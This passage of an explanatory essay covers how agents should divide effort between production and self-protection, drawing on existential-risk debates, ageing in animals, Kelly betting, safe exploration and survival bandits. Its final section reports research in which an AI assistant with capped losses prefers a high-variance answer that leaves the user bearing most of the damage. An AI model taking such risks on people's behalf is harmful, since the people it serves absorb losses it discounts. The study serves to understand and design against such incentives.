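The prospect of safety raises the best protection share. Suppose the furniture maker has one more year in the wooden workshop, with its 5% unprotected hazard, before moving to a stone building where the hazard is 0.01% without any effort and the expected total from then on is a million chairs. A furniture maker who doesn't discount should spend the whole of this last dangerous year on fire prevention. Spending the final fifth of the week on it means making 20 fewer chairs, but it lowers the risk from 0.09% to 0.03%, which saves about 580 expected chairs. Under a constant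 hazard, a share of 100% made no sense because the workshop would never make any chairs. At a discount rate of 5%, the best share in the dangerous year is 32%, compared with 21% if the danger were going to continue.

The values in Thorstad's table fall steeply from left to right because the risk stays at 20% in every dangerous century after the first. A single agent that could protect itself throughout would have much better odds. For example, the furniture maker would have about a 97% chance of getting through a hundred dangerous years with full-time fire prevention.

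Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make protection extremely valuable but finds the arguments for expecting one weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by acting as a single community instead of as rival nations. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much at stake as one of those countries has now. Thorstad doubts that this could produce the enormous fall in risk required. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, against one in six for all risks combined, and an engineered disease could travel between planets with the settlers. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of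 the best arguments but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main source is probably new technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by managing other risks.

We also have reasons to expect the risk to fall even if no one becomes wiser. Sittler observes that if a few causes, such as war and pandemics, account for most of the danger, humanity would almost certainly have brought them under control if it survived another thousand centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that arise once, during a transition. Inventing a dangerous technology may be a one-time risk, and assuming a constant hazard rate then means counting it again in every later century. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's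 long-term survival at 5 or 10%, but only as a personal judgement. The argument is weaker if dangerous inventions keep coming. Sittler calculates that if reaching technological maturity requires 500 inventions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity has less than a 1% chance of reaching it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has replied that the time of perils doesn't need to be likely, because a 1% chance of it may be enough in expected-value terms. The table supports this. A 1% chance of the most favourable case, worth 160 centuries, contributes 1.6 centuries, sixteen times what the same cut is worth under constant risk. A one in 1,600 chance would contribute as much as the constant-risk case.

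Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that nobody has justified the 1%. The favourable case requires a very high risk now, a fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and no relapse for a million years or more. Thorstad argues that most detailed stories about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities, and that their supporters can't raise them just by pointing out how much would be at stake. In a comment on the essay, Yetter-Chappell responded that the 1% was an illustration, and that the 2023 paper had treated showing the hypothesis to be "inconclusive" as enough to set it aside. Yetter-Chappell is right that an unproven hypothesis can still dominate an expected value. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if the probability is very small, and the criticisms of wisdom, wealth and space settlement don't establish that. But neither side has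 a method for estimating the probability, and the value of protection depends heavily on it.

### Repair and ageing in animals

Researchers can use animals to test whether unremovable risk reduces self-protection. In 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed what became the disposable soma theory, which treats ageing as the result of limiting repair. An organism has to copy the genetic information in its eggs and sperm accurately, since its descendants will inherit any errors. It can copy that information less accurately in the rest of its body, the soma. Kirkwood suggested that enough accuracy to prevent ageing might be "a luxury our genes do better to forego", as quoted in *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*. The version described earlier, in which an organism divides its resources, dates from the 1980s.

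Supporters of the theory used it to predict that populations with more deaths from outside causes should evolve to put less into repair and to age faster, which matches the case of the dam. If predators are likely to kill an animal soon anyway, a body that could last for decades wastes resources.

Opossums seemed to confirm the prediction. Those on Sapelo Island, off Georgia, have lived without predators for about 9,000 years, or roughly 4,000 generations. Steven Austad, then at Harvard, compared them with mainland opossums. As the Deseret News reported in *possums hang in there longer on easy street*, opossums normally live only two or three years, and two-year-old mothers have fewer and smaller young than one-year-olds. On Sapelo, two-year-olds had larger litters than one-year-olds. The animal lifespan database AnAge adds in *Lifespan, longevity, and ageing* that opossums on predator-free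 islands live longer, start breeding later, have smaller litters and appear to age more slowly. But islands also differ from the mainland in other ways, such as crowding and food supply, and a comparison with one island can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having no predators.

Guppies in Trinidad allow a better comparison, because waterfalls keep large predators out of the upper parts of some streams. Reznick, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies*, compared fish from a dangerous site and a safer site in each of two river systems. They studied the second generation born in a laboratory without predators, so that any differences between the populations would be inherited. Fish from the dangerous sites matured earlier, had more young in each litter and bred more often, as the theory predicts.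 But they also had lower death rates throughout their lives and a longer median lifespan.

In a further analysis of the experiment, *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies*, Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005) divided each life into three parts and found that the fish from dangerous sites lived longer because they bred for longer. Females typically gave birth every 22 to 35 days and produced an average of 15 to 28 litters, depending on the group. About 60% outlived their ability to breed, and the time after the last litter averaged 13.6% of the whole lifespan. Predation had no detectable effect on this final period, when a guppy can do nothing more for its offspring.

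The guppies contradict the prediction, but the prediction may never have followed from the theory. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* shows why. Suppose that a new predator adds the same death rate, γ, at every age. An animal's chance of reaching age x is multiplied by e^(−γx). In a population that grows at rate r, offspring born later also count for less, by a factor of e^(−rx), because they will make up a smaller part of a larger population. The two factors combine into e^(−(r + γ)x). For a given pattern of births and other deaths, only one value of r + γ is possible, so when γ rises, r falls by exactly the same amount:

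r(θ, γ) = r(θ, 0) − γ.

θ is how the animal divides its resources between repair and reproduction. The predator lowers the growth rate equally for every θ, so the best division stays the same. An animal that delays breeding for a year to repair its body may be eaten during that year, but so may the offspring it would otherwise have had.

This matches the workshop that reinvests everything. With a growth rate of 3%, its best share is 42% whether the dam's annual chance of bursting is zero, 1% or 20%. For a workshop with steady output, the best share is 80%, 44% and zero at those same three risks.

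No animal population grows forever, however, and the effect of predators on repair depends on what stops the growth. Suppose crowding kills newborns until each parent only replaces itself. Natural selection then favours the animals that produce the most offspring over a lifetime. If an animal uses a share s of its resources for repair and could otherwise have b offspring a year, its lifetime number of offspring is (1 − s)b/(γ + h(s)), which is the steady-output formula again. More predators should then mean less repair. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* compares ten forms of population regulation and explains how extra deaths can favour faster ageing, slower ageing or neither. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* likewise attributes much of the controversy to differences in what crowding affects.

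*Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging* proposes that predators leave more food for the surviving guppies. Predators at the dangerous sites also preferred large adults, so the risk of death varied with age. The risk may also have been partly removable. Carlson, Hilborn and colleagues (2007) point out in *Predation by Bears Drives Senescence in Natural Populations of Salmon* that the classic theory usually ignores how an animal's condition affects its chance of being killed. If predators catch weak animals first, maintaining the body helps protect against them, and more predators could then favour more repair.

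Some experiments have supported the original prediction. *Parallel evolution of senescence in annual fishes in response to extrinsic mortality* cites work on fruit flies in which changing the death rate from outside causes led to the evolution of slower ageing. The mixed results would make sense if some populations behave like the steady workshop and others like the compounding one. But they don't confirm that explanation, because few of the studies measured how crowding limited the population or how much being healthier helped an animal escape its predators.

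## What if the risks, or the worth of protection, are unknown?

A furniture maker who moves into an unfamiliar building may not know how likely it is to burn down. Suppose they think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year. The workshop would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% and ten years at 10%, so its expected life is 505 years. The average hazard is 5.05%, but a workshop known to face that hazard would last only about 20 years on average. Averaging the hazards first therefore greatly underestimates the workshop's expected life, because nearly all of the 505 years comes from the possibility that the hazard is low.

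### Survival as evidence

The workshop's chance of lasting 50 years is 95% at the low hazard and 0.7% at the high one. If the workshop is still standing after 50 years, the furniture maker should put the probability of the high hazard at 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.9512), or about 0.7%.

| Years without a fire | Chance of lasting this long | Probability that the hazard is 10% | Average hazard, given survival |
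|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 68% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 25 | 53% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The building is no safer in year 50 than in year 1. The average hazard falls only because dangerous buildings tend to burn early.

Survival is much weaker evidence about small hazards. If the hazard were either 0.1% or 0.01% a year, 50 years without a fire would move even odds only to 49:51 in favor of the lower, yet the workshop would last ten times as long on average at the lower hazard. An estimate of expected life can therefore depend mainly on which of two small hazards is the true one, and past survival barely helps to tell them apart. Past survival is also weak evidence about a danger that has just arrived, such as a new stove.

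The biologist Peter Sozou used this effect in 1998 to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards less and less steeply as the delay grows. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the mathematics. Suppose a reward can disappear at an unknown hazard λ, and beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the reward is still there at time t is

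∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists often find in experiments. With a mean hazard of 5%, the hazard given survival falls to 2.5% after 20 years and 0.5% after 180. The chance of surviving a century is 17%, compared with 0.7% at a known hazard of 5%. The expected life is infinite because the distribution gives some probability to hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

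An agent with these beliefs has no reason to abandon its plans, though hyperbolic discounters are known for doing so. It discounts the distant future gently because, if it survives that long, it will have learned that the hazard is probably low. Its plan already accounts for this change in belief.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applied the same arithmetic to interest rates. Suppose the right rate for the next few centuries is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. A payment of £1 million in 100 years is worth £368,000 today at 1% and about £900 at 7%, so its expected value is about £184,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only £18,000. Weitzman's point is that one should average the discount factors, not the rates. If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, the effective rate at time t is

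R(t) = Σ pⱼ rⱼ e^(−rⱼt) / Σ pⱼ e^(−rⱼt).

The weights match a survivor's beliefs about the hazard. As t grows, the lowest rate outweighs all the others, and R(t) falls towards it. In the example, the effective rate falls from 4% now to 1.01% in a century.

This requires the uncertainty to persist. If rates kept returning to a known average, no scenario would stay at 1% long enough to dominate expected utility. The unlikely runs of luck that Eden and colleagues study dominate it for the same mathematical reason, but no shock has to last forever.

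### The allocation rule with unknown hazards

Suppose the agent must choose one protection share s and keep to it. There are several possible worlds, and world i has probability pᵢ and hazard hᵢ(s). The agent maximizes

V(s) = (1 − s)Y · Σ pᵢ/(ρ + hᵢ(s)).

Setting the slope to zero and multiplying by s, as before, gives

s/(1 − s) = Σ wᵢ · εᵢhᵢ/(ρ + hᵢ),

where εᵢ is the elasticity of protection in world i and the weight wᵢ is proportional to pᵢ/(ρ + hᵢ). Each term is what the original allocation rule would recommend if the agent knew it was in that world. The weights favour worlds in which the agent would last a long time, since those contain most of its expected output.

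If the agent doesn't discount, faces no unremovable risk and knows the elasticity, not knowing the level of danger doesn't affect the best share for protection, because the hazards cancel. With a positive discount rate, the best share is higher in more dangerous worlds, but those worlds get less weight. Uncertainty about the danger therefore lowers the best share below what it would be if the hazard were known to equal its average. Suppose a furniture maker has a discount rate of 1% and fire prevention that works exponentially with k = 5. The unprotected hazard is either 0.5%, for which the best share is 11%, or 20%, for which it is 60%. If the hazard were known to equal the average of the two, the best share would be 53%. With even odds on the two, it is only 19%, because the safe world has 88% of the weight.

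Uncertainty about a risk that the agent can't remove has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the furniture maker doesn't discount, faces an unprotected fire hazard of 5%, and lives below a dam with a 1% chance of bursting each year. The best share to devote to fire prevention was 44%. If the dam's chance of bursting is instead either zero or 2%, with equal probability, the best share rises to 79%. Fire prevention achieves little if the dam is weak, but it can preserve the workshop for a thousand years if the dam is sound, and that possibility dominates the average.

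An agent that can revise its share for protection has more reason to protect itself early. If the furniture maker with the 19% share will learn the true hazard after a year, the best share for this year is about 48%. If the building turns out to be dangerous, the furniture maker will protect it heavily from then on, so the workshop is worth more than at a fixed 19%, and there is more to lose this year.

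### If protection may not work

In *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, Li and Peter (2018) studied precautions whose effectiveness is uncertain, such as a sprinkler that may fail. For a single possible loss, this uncertainty doesn't change what self-protection is worth if the average effect stays the same. The person with £200 and logarithmic utility would pay about £27.40 to cut the chance of losing £100 from 65% to 35%. They would pay the same for a measure equally likely to cut it to 10% or 60%, because expected utility depends only on the average chance of loss.

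Self-insurance is different because the uncertainty affects how much money the person has left. A risk-averse person would pay less for a measure that shrinks a loss by an unpredictable amount, but might still choose to do more of it. In one of Li and Peter's examples, uncertainty raises the best level of self-insurance by about 9%. In that example, extra effort reduces the loss most when the loss is large, which is when money matters most. The published version (Li and Peter, 2021) also highlights cases in which such uncertainty raises effort.

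The neutral result for self-protection doesn't extend to a danger that recurs, because lifetime output is not proportional to the hazard. Suppose that fire prevention either works exponentially, with k = 5, or does nothing. The unprotected hazard is 5%, and the furniture maker doesn't discount and can't revise the share later. If prevention certainly works, the best share for prevention is 80%. With a 50% chance that it works, the best share is still just under 80%, and with a 10% chance it is 76%. If the chance is below about 7%, the best share drops straight to zero.

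If prevention has only a 10% chance of working, the furniture maker will probably waste the three-quarters of each week spent on it. The expected total is still about 2,600 chairs, compared with 2,000 without protection, because the workshop would make more than 21,000 if prevention worked. Even a 1% discount rate reverses the decision, making it best to spend no time on protection.

### Overestimating an edge

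A gambler who misjudges the odds can bet far too much or too little. The next table shows what happens in the game with a 60% chance of winning if the gambler makes the Kelly bet based on a mistaken estimate of that chance, or half that bet.

| Believed chance of winning | Kelly stake | Typical growth per round | Half the Kelly stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
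| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 65% | 30% | 1.5% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 60% | −8% | 30% | 1.5% |

An error of five percentage points reduces growth by about the same amount in either direction. Larger errors do more harm when the gambler is too optimistic, because a gambler who is too pessimistic stops betting and keeps the money. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, derive a simple approximation for small edges. If the true chance of winning is 0.5 + δ and the gambler's estimate is off by ξ, growth is 2(δ² − ξ²) when the gambler bets and zero otherwise. Growth turns negative once the gambler believes the edge is more than twice its true size.

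A gambler who bets half the Kelly stake gets about three-quarters of the full stake's growth if the estimate of the edge is right, and still makes money if the estimate is three times the true edge. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends fractional stakes for this reason. In an example from *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), a trader's estimates lead her to put 70% of her money into a bet when she should put in 50%, and halving her stakes removes the excess.

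Not knowing the odds isn't by itself a reason to bet less. Expected logarithmic growth is linear in the chance of winning, so a gambler who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70% should stake 20%, the same as if it were known to be 60%. The case for a smaller stake depends on estimates that look attractive being too high on average. Aldous and Bruss distinguish unbiased estimates, whose errors average zero for any given true probability, from calibrated ones, for which events the gambler rates at 60% happen 60% of the time.

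Unbiased estimates can still lead to overbetting. Suppose the true edges on offer vary around zero, and the gambler's errors vary just as widely. On average, half of any apparent edge is error, so half the Kelly stake for that apparent edge is exactly right. A gambler whose estimates are already calibrated doesn't need this correction. Gamblers can move towards calibration by keeping records. If only 15% of the events they rated at 20% have happened, they can treat their next estimate of 20% as 15%.

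The right fraction therefore depends on how large the errors are relative to the edges. In the 60% game, if errors are typically about ten percentage points, Aldous and Bruss's formula gives average growth of about 0.5% a round, and halving every stake would raise it to 1.2%. If errors are typically two points, halving the stakes would lower growth from 1.9% to 1.5%. In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve on the plain Kelly rule, perhaps because a gambler who doesn't know the true edge can't tell which case applies.

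Ziemba (2013), in *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers*, advises investors never to bet more than the Kelly stake and usually to bet less. He gives the example of an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling the money, a 19% chance of returning it and a 1% chance of losing it all. The Kelly stake is 97.5% of the fund, but Pabrai put in 10%. If the chance of losing the whole investment were really 15%, and the chance of only getting the money back 5%, a fund that repeatedly staked 97.5% would shrink in the long run, while one that staked 10% would still grow by about 6% a round.

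Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, argue instead that the Kelly rule can be too cautious. If a bet could lose any multiple of the stake, however improbably, the rule may forbid betting at all. Someone who estimated the odds from a sample of past results would see no such losses and would bet much more. Refusing every bet because of such an improbable loss does seem excessive, but a sample can also miss a loss that would ruin the gambler. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) considers adding options to the portfolio. This can improve growth when the investor's model is wrong, though the price of the options determines which errors they help with.

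Erring on the side of caution doesn't always work when choosing the protection share. For the furniture maker whose best share is 80%, choosing 60% reduces the expected total by about a quarter, but choosing 100% reduces it to zero. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their analysis. Mistaking a hazard of 1% for 0.1% is an error of less than one percentage point, but it makes the expected life look ten times as long.

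### Ambiguity aversion and worst cases

All these calculations assume that the agent can put a probability on each possible world. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, or can give only a range for each probability. Many people dislike such situations. They would rather bet on a fair coin than on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colours they don't know, whichever colour they choose. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. An extreme version is the worst-case rule, under which the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value in the least favourable possible world.

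The table applies three rules to the furniture maker with a 1% discount rate, whose unprotected hazard is either 0.5% or 20%. The ambiguity-averse rule averages the logarithms of the two expected totals, so a low total in either world counts for more.

| Rule | Protection share | Discounted chairs if the hazard is 0.5% | Discounted chairs if the hazard is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even odds | 19% | 6,800 | 930 |
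| Ambiguity aversion | 45% | 5,200 | 1,800 |
| Worst case | 60% | 3,900 | 2,000 |

Taking logarithms removes the extra weight that expected value gives to long-lived worlds, so each world counts only in proportion to its probability. Being cautious about ambiguity more than doubles the protection share here.

But the worst-case rule can also lower the share that goes to protection. If the dam's chance of bursting is either zero or 2%, the worst case is 2%, for which the best share is 35%, compared with 79% under expected value. If fire prevention might be useless, the worst case is that it is, so the best share under the rule is zero. Published results are also divided. Li and Peter note that Arthur Snow found in 2011 that greater ambiguity aversion raises self-protection, while David Alary, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich gave conditions in 2013 under which it lowers it.

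The argument for expected value is that it uses everything the agent believes and changes smoothly as the evidence changes. A worst-case rule depends heavily on which worlds are on the list. Adding one far-fetched world in which every precaution is useless and the hazard is 50% would change the 60% in the table to zero. Ambiguity aversion can also lead people to spend too much on protection. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* reports surveys of what households would pay to remove three small risks from drinking water: traces of prescription drugs, chemicals from plastic bottles and the weedkiller atrazine. It judges the amounts unreasonably large and finds the bias greatest where the risks are most ambiguous. These results suggest that people overreact to these risks, but they don't show that an agent should trust a probability it has made up.

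The argument for caution is strongest when the probabilities are little better than guesses. The 19% share depends mostly on the building being safe, which it may not be. If it is dangerous, the furniture maker loses more than half of the attainable output. A rule that performs reasonably well in both cases protects against a mistaken guess, but a rule based on a cut-off does not. Suppose an organization follows the 99% Value-at-Risk rule that Chong analyses and stops adding protection once it estimates a 0.9% chance of loss. If the true chance is 1.1%, its Value-at-Risk is the full loss rather than zero.

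An agent's choices may not be enough to identify the rule it follows. Eden and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Tomasz Strzalecki that an expected-utility maximizer can make the same choices as someone who distrusts their own model and guards against its errors. In Eden and colleagues' setting, this holds for an investor with constant η who faces independent shocks, so a highly risk-averse investor who knows the odds would make the same choices as one who doubts them.

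### Learning when a mistake can be fatal

An agent that is unsure of the danger could try to find out more. Some of the long-horizon investors described earlier would give up no growth for information, but knowing the true hazard in advance would raise the expected total for the furniture maker in the table from about 3,900 chairs to 4,500. However, some ways of finding out, such as lighting a small fire to see whether it spreads, could destroy the workshop.

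Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents that know only that some computable process governs their environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its behaviour eventually approaches the best value still available to it. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as it does as well as anything could from inside the trap.

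Cohen and colleagues proved that even this standard is incompatible with staying safe. Their main assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment ever has a value that approaches the maximum. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause the event or reach a point at which it becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

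The proof shows that such an agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose it tries one nine times and never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give maximal rewards forever after a tenth attempt. The agent would fall short in that environment, so it can't stop at nine, and the same argument applies to any other number. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

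A slightly weaker result applies to agents that approach optimal behaviour only on average over time. For these agents, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Cohen and colleagues note that three well-known designs for exploring agents lead to the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

"Incapacitated" here describes any agent that permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction with more than a negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a severe loss for a capable agent in the real world, much as a hospital patient who isn't allowed a pen loses more than a means of self-harm. But an agent that had made itself indestructible would also fit the definition, so the theorem doesn't imply that every incapacitated agent ends up badly off, though it gives no reason to expect indestructibility.

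A value-maximizing agent can fall outside the theorem by leaving some things unlearned. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worthwhile, because it raises expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying. It may miss a permanent improvement, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. One co-author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

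Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes lets the mentor choose, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The proof requires that rewards beyond a bounded horizon count for little, and that Mentee's set of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's actual one. Mentee's safety also depends on the mentor's, because the method doesn't prevent a reckless mentor from making a fatal mistake.

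Under Vanessa Kosoy's related but stricter method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total shortfall from ideal behaviour stays finite. That guarantee applies only to environments with a finite number of fully observable states, where the agent can recognize that it has been in the same situation before.

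## When does the prospect of ruin make an agent take more risk?

A workshop with £10 left that loses £100 on a bad order can pay only £10, so someone else bears the other £90. Under this limited liability, a ruined agent does not bear losses beyond what it had. An agent can therefore find a gamble attractive even when it would be bad for anyone who had to cover the full loss.

### The survival bandit

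In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Filipo Perotto and colleagues proposed a version with a risk of ruin in *Open Problem* (2019), and Riou, Honda and Sugiyama worked out its theory in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). The agent starts with a budget and adds each round's reward, which may be negative. It stops after a set number of rounds, or as soon as the budget reaches zero. Their main example is a trial of two medicines, in which an ethics committee decides beforehand how bad the patients' combined results may get before the trial stops.

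In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent can use the early rounds to explore because a bad choice lowers only that round's reward. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a budget of 3, wins or loses 1 each round, and is ruined if the budget reaches 0. One option wins 60% of the time and the other 40%. An agent that always chose the better option would have a 30% chance of eventual ruin, and trying the worse option once, in the first round, raises this to 35%. The better option earns about 200 over 1,000 rounds, so that single trial reduces average earnings by about 10, compared with 0.4 if ruin were impossible. Over 10,000 rounds, the reduction is about 100.

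This is why no strategy can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as Riou and colleagues found. They looked instead for strategies that can't be improved for one set of options without doing worse on another. A small budget therefore calls for caution from the start when many rounds remain, but it can favor more risk when few are left.

### Limited liability against future survival

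Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, removed the learning from this problem. Their agent knows the odds of every action and maximizes its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. If its budget is b and an action brings a reward R, the budget changes by max(−b, R), so it can't fall below zero. At zero the agent stops for good. The value of having budget b at time t is

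v_t(b) = max over actions a of { E[max(−b, R_a)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) · v_{t+1}(b′) },

where the sum covers only budgets b′ above zero. The first term is this round's expected reward, with any loss cut off at b. It favours risky actions, because the agent ignores the part of a loss that it can't pay. The second term is the expected reward from later rounds, which the agent gets only if it survives. It favours safe actions.

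An agent's rewards always add up to its final budget minus its starting budget, so this agent is maximizing its expected final budget. If it is ruined, it loses its current budget b and whatever it would have gained later, which is almost nothing when the budget is small and the game is nearly over.

### The assistant that risks a disaster

The main example is an AI assistant helping a person with a difficult problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it reaches zero. The assistant has three possible actions.

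| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The extreme answer has an ordinary expected reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. With a budget of 10, the assistant can lose only 10, so its expected reward rises to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The same cap raises the moderate answer from 7 to 8. Losses of 20 and 100 are now equally bad for the assistant, so it picks the extreme answer, which is less likely to cause a loss. The person bears the rest of the damage. In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50 and the moderate answer above 50, because it then has more to lose.

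A longer conversation reverses the choice. Once the budget reaches 21, a moderate answer can't end the conversation, because a loss of 20 still leaves 1. Starting from 10, the assistant can get to 21 safely by asking for more detail eleven times. It can also get there in two rounds, with one extreme answer and one request for detail, in either order. The quick route saves nine rounds, each worth about 7 once the assistant can safely give moderate answers, for a total of about 63. But it brings a 5% chance of losing the rest of the conversation. With n rounds left, that risk costs about

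0.05 × 7n = 0.35n,

which exceeds 63 when n is more than about 180. With 100 rounds left, the best plan still includes an extreme answer. With 200 left, the assistant should ask for detail eleven times. Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved the problem by computer and also found that the assistant drops the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

### Conditions for caution and for risk-taking

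More generally, an agent with a large enough budget provably ignores ruin and takes the action with the highest ordinary expected reward. A budget is certainly large enough if it exceeds the largest possible loss per round multiplied by the number of rounds left, because nothing can then ruin the agent.

At low budgets the horizon matters. Let β be the smallest improvement in the chance of surviving this round that the safest action offers over any other. Let ε be the most that the agent could give up in immediate reward by choosing the safest action, and let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values of continuing, across all the budgets it might have. The agent chooses the safest action whenever

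β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max.

v_max grows with the horizon, but the gap between v_max and v_min may not grow much, because an agent that starts poor can build up its budget and then do as well as a rich one. In that case, the right side shrinks towards zero, and even a tiny improvement in survival is enough to make the agent play safe.

Near the end of the game, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the largest upside, meaning the expected reward from good outcomes alone. In the last round, the theorem guarantees this choice if the action's upside exceeds that of every other action by at least the budget.

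These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. In the assistant example, the condition for caution holds only when at least about 440 rounds are left, but caution is already best with about 180 left. The condition for risk-taking in the last round guarantees the extreme answer only up to a budget of 0.5, but the assistant prefers that answer up to a budget of 50. The theorems therefore predict the direction of each effect much better than its size.

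A second numerical experiment, with ten randomly generated actions and rewards between −20 and 20, showed the same pattern. With few rounds and a low budget, the agent expected to earn more than the best action's ordinary average because it didn't count losses beyond its budget. Over more rounds, it earned less than that average because it often had to choose safer actions.

A long horizon leads to caution here because rewards add up and a win doesn't enlarge later rewards. The gambler who cared only about expected money staked everything no matter how many rounds remained, because each win doubled the money available for the next bet. The firm that is cautious near zero is like the assistant with many rounds left, because the firm has a valuable business to lose.

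### Two coins and five language models

In a simpler example, a player starts with $1 and chooses each round between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin pays $10 or costs $10, with equal probability. The golden coin is worth nothing on average, so a player who had to cover every loss would never choose it. But with three rounds, a player who can lose only $1 should choose it first, because the expected final wealth is $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time gives $11, while starting with gold gives about $10 on average.

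Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on this game. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and the answers are hard to interpret. The prompt required a loser to "pay up" $10 but didn't specify whether a bankrupt player would still owe the unpaid $9. If so, silver is the right choice, and GPT-4o did describe the result of a loss as a balance of −$9. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer for ten rounds by subtracting the full $10 for a loss, which it hadn't done in the three-round game. The experiment suggests that a model can find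 the advantage of limited liability by working through the rules, but not that it will do so reliably.

### Why larger penalties don't help

Changing the penalty for a disaster from −100 to −1,000 has no effect on an assistant with a budget of 10, which still counts the loss as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative instead. They prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks it. In the example, raising the reward for a neutral response from 1 to more than 9 would make the assistant ask for more detail in the last round. Raising the reward for a satisfied user would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies users most often.

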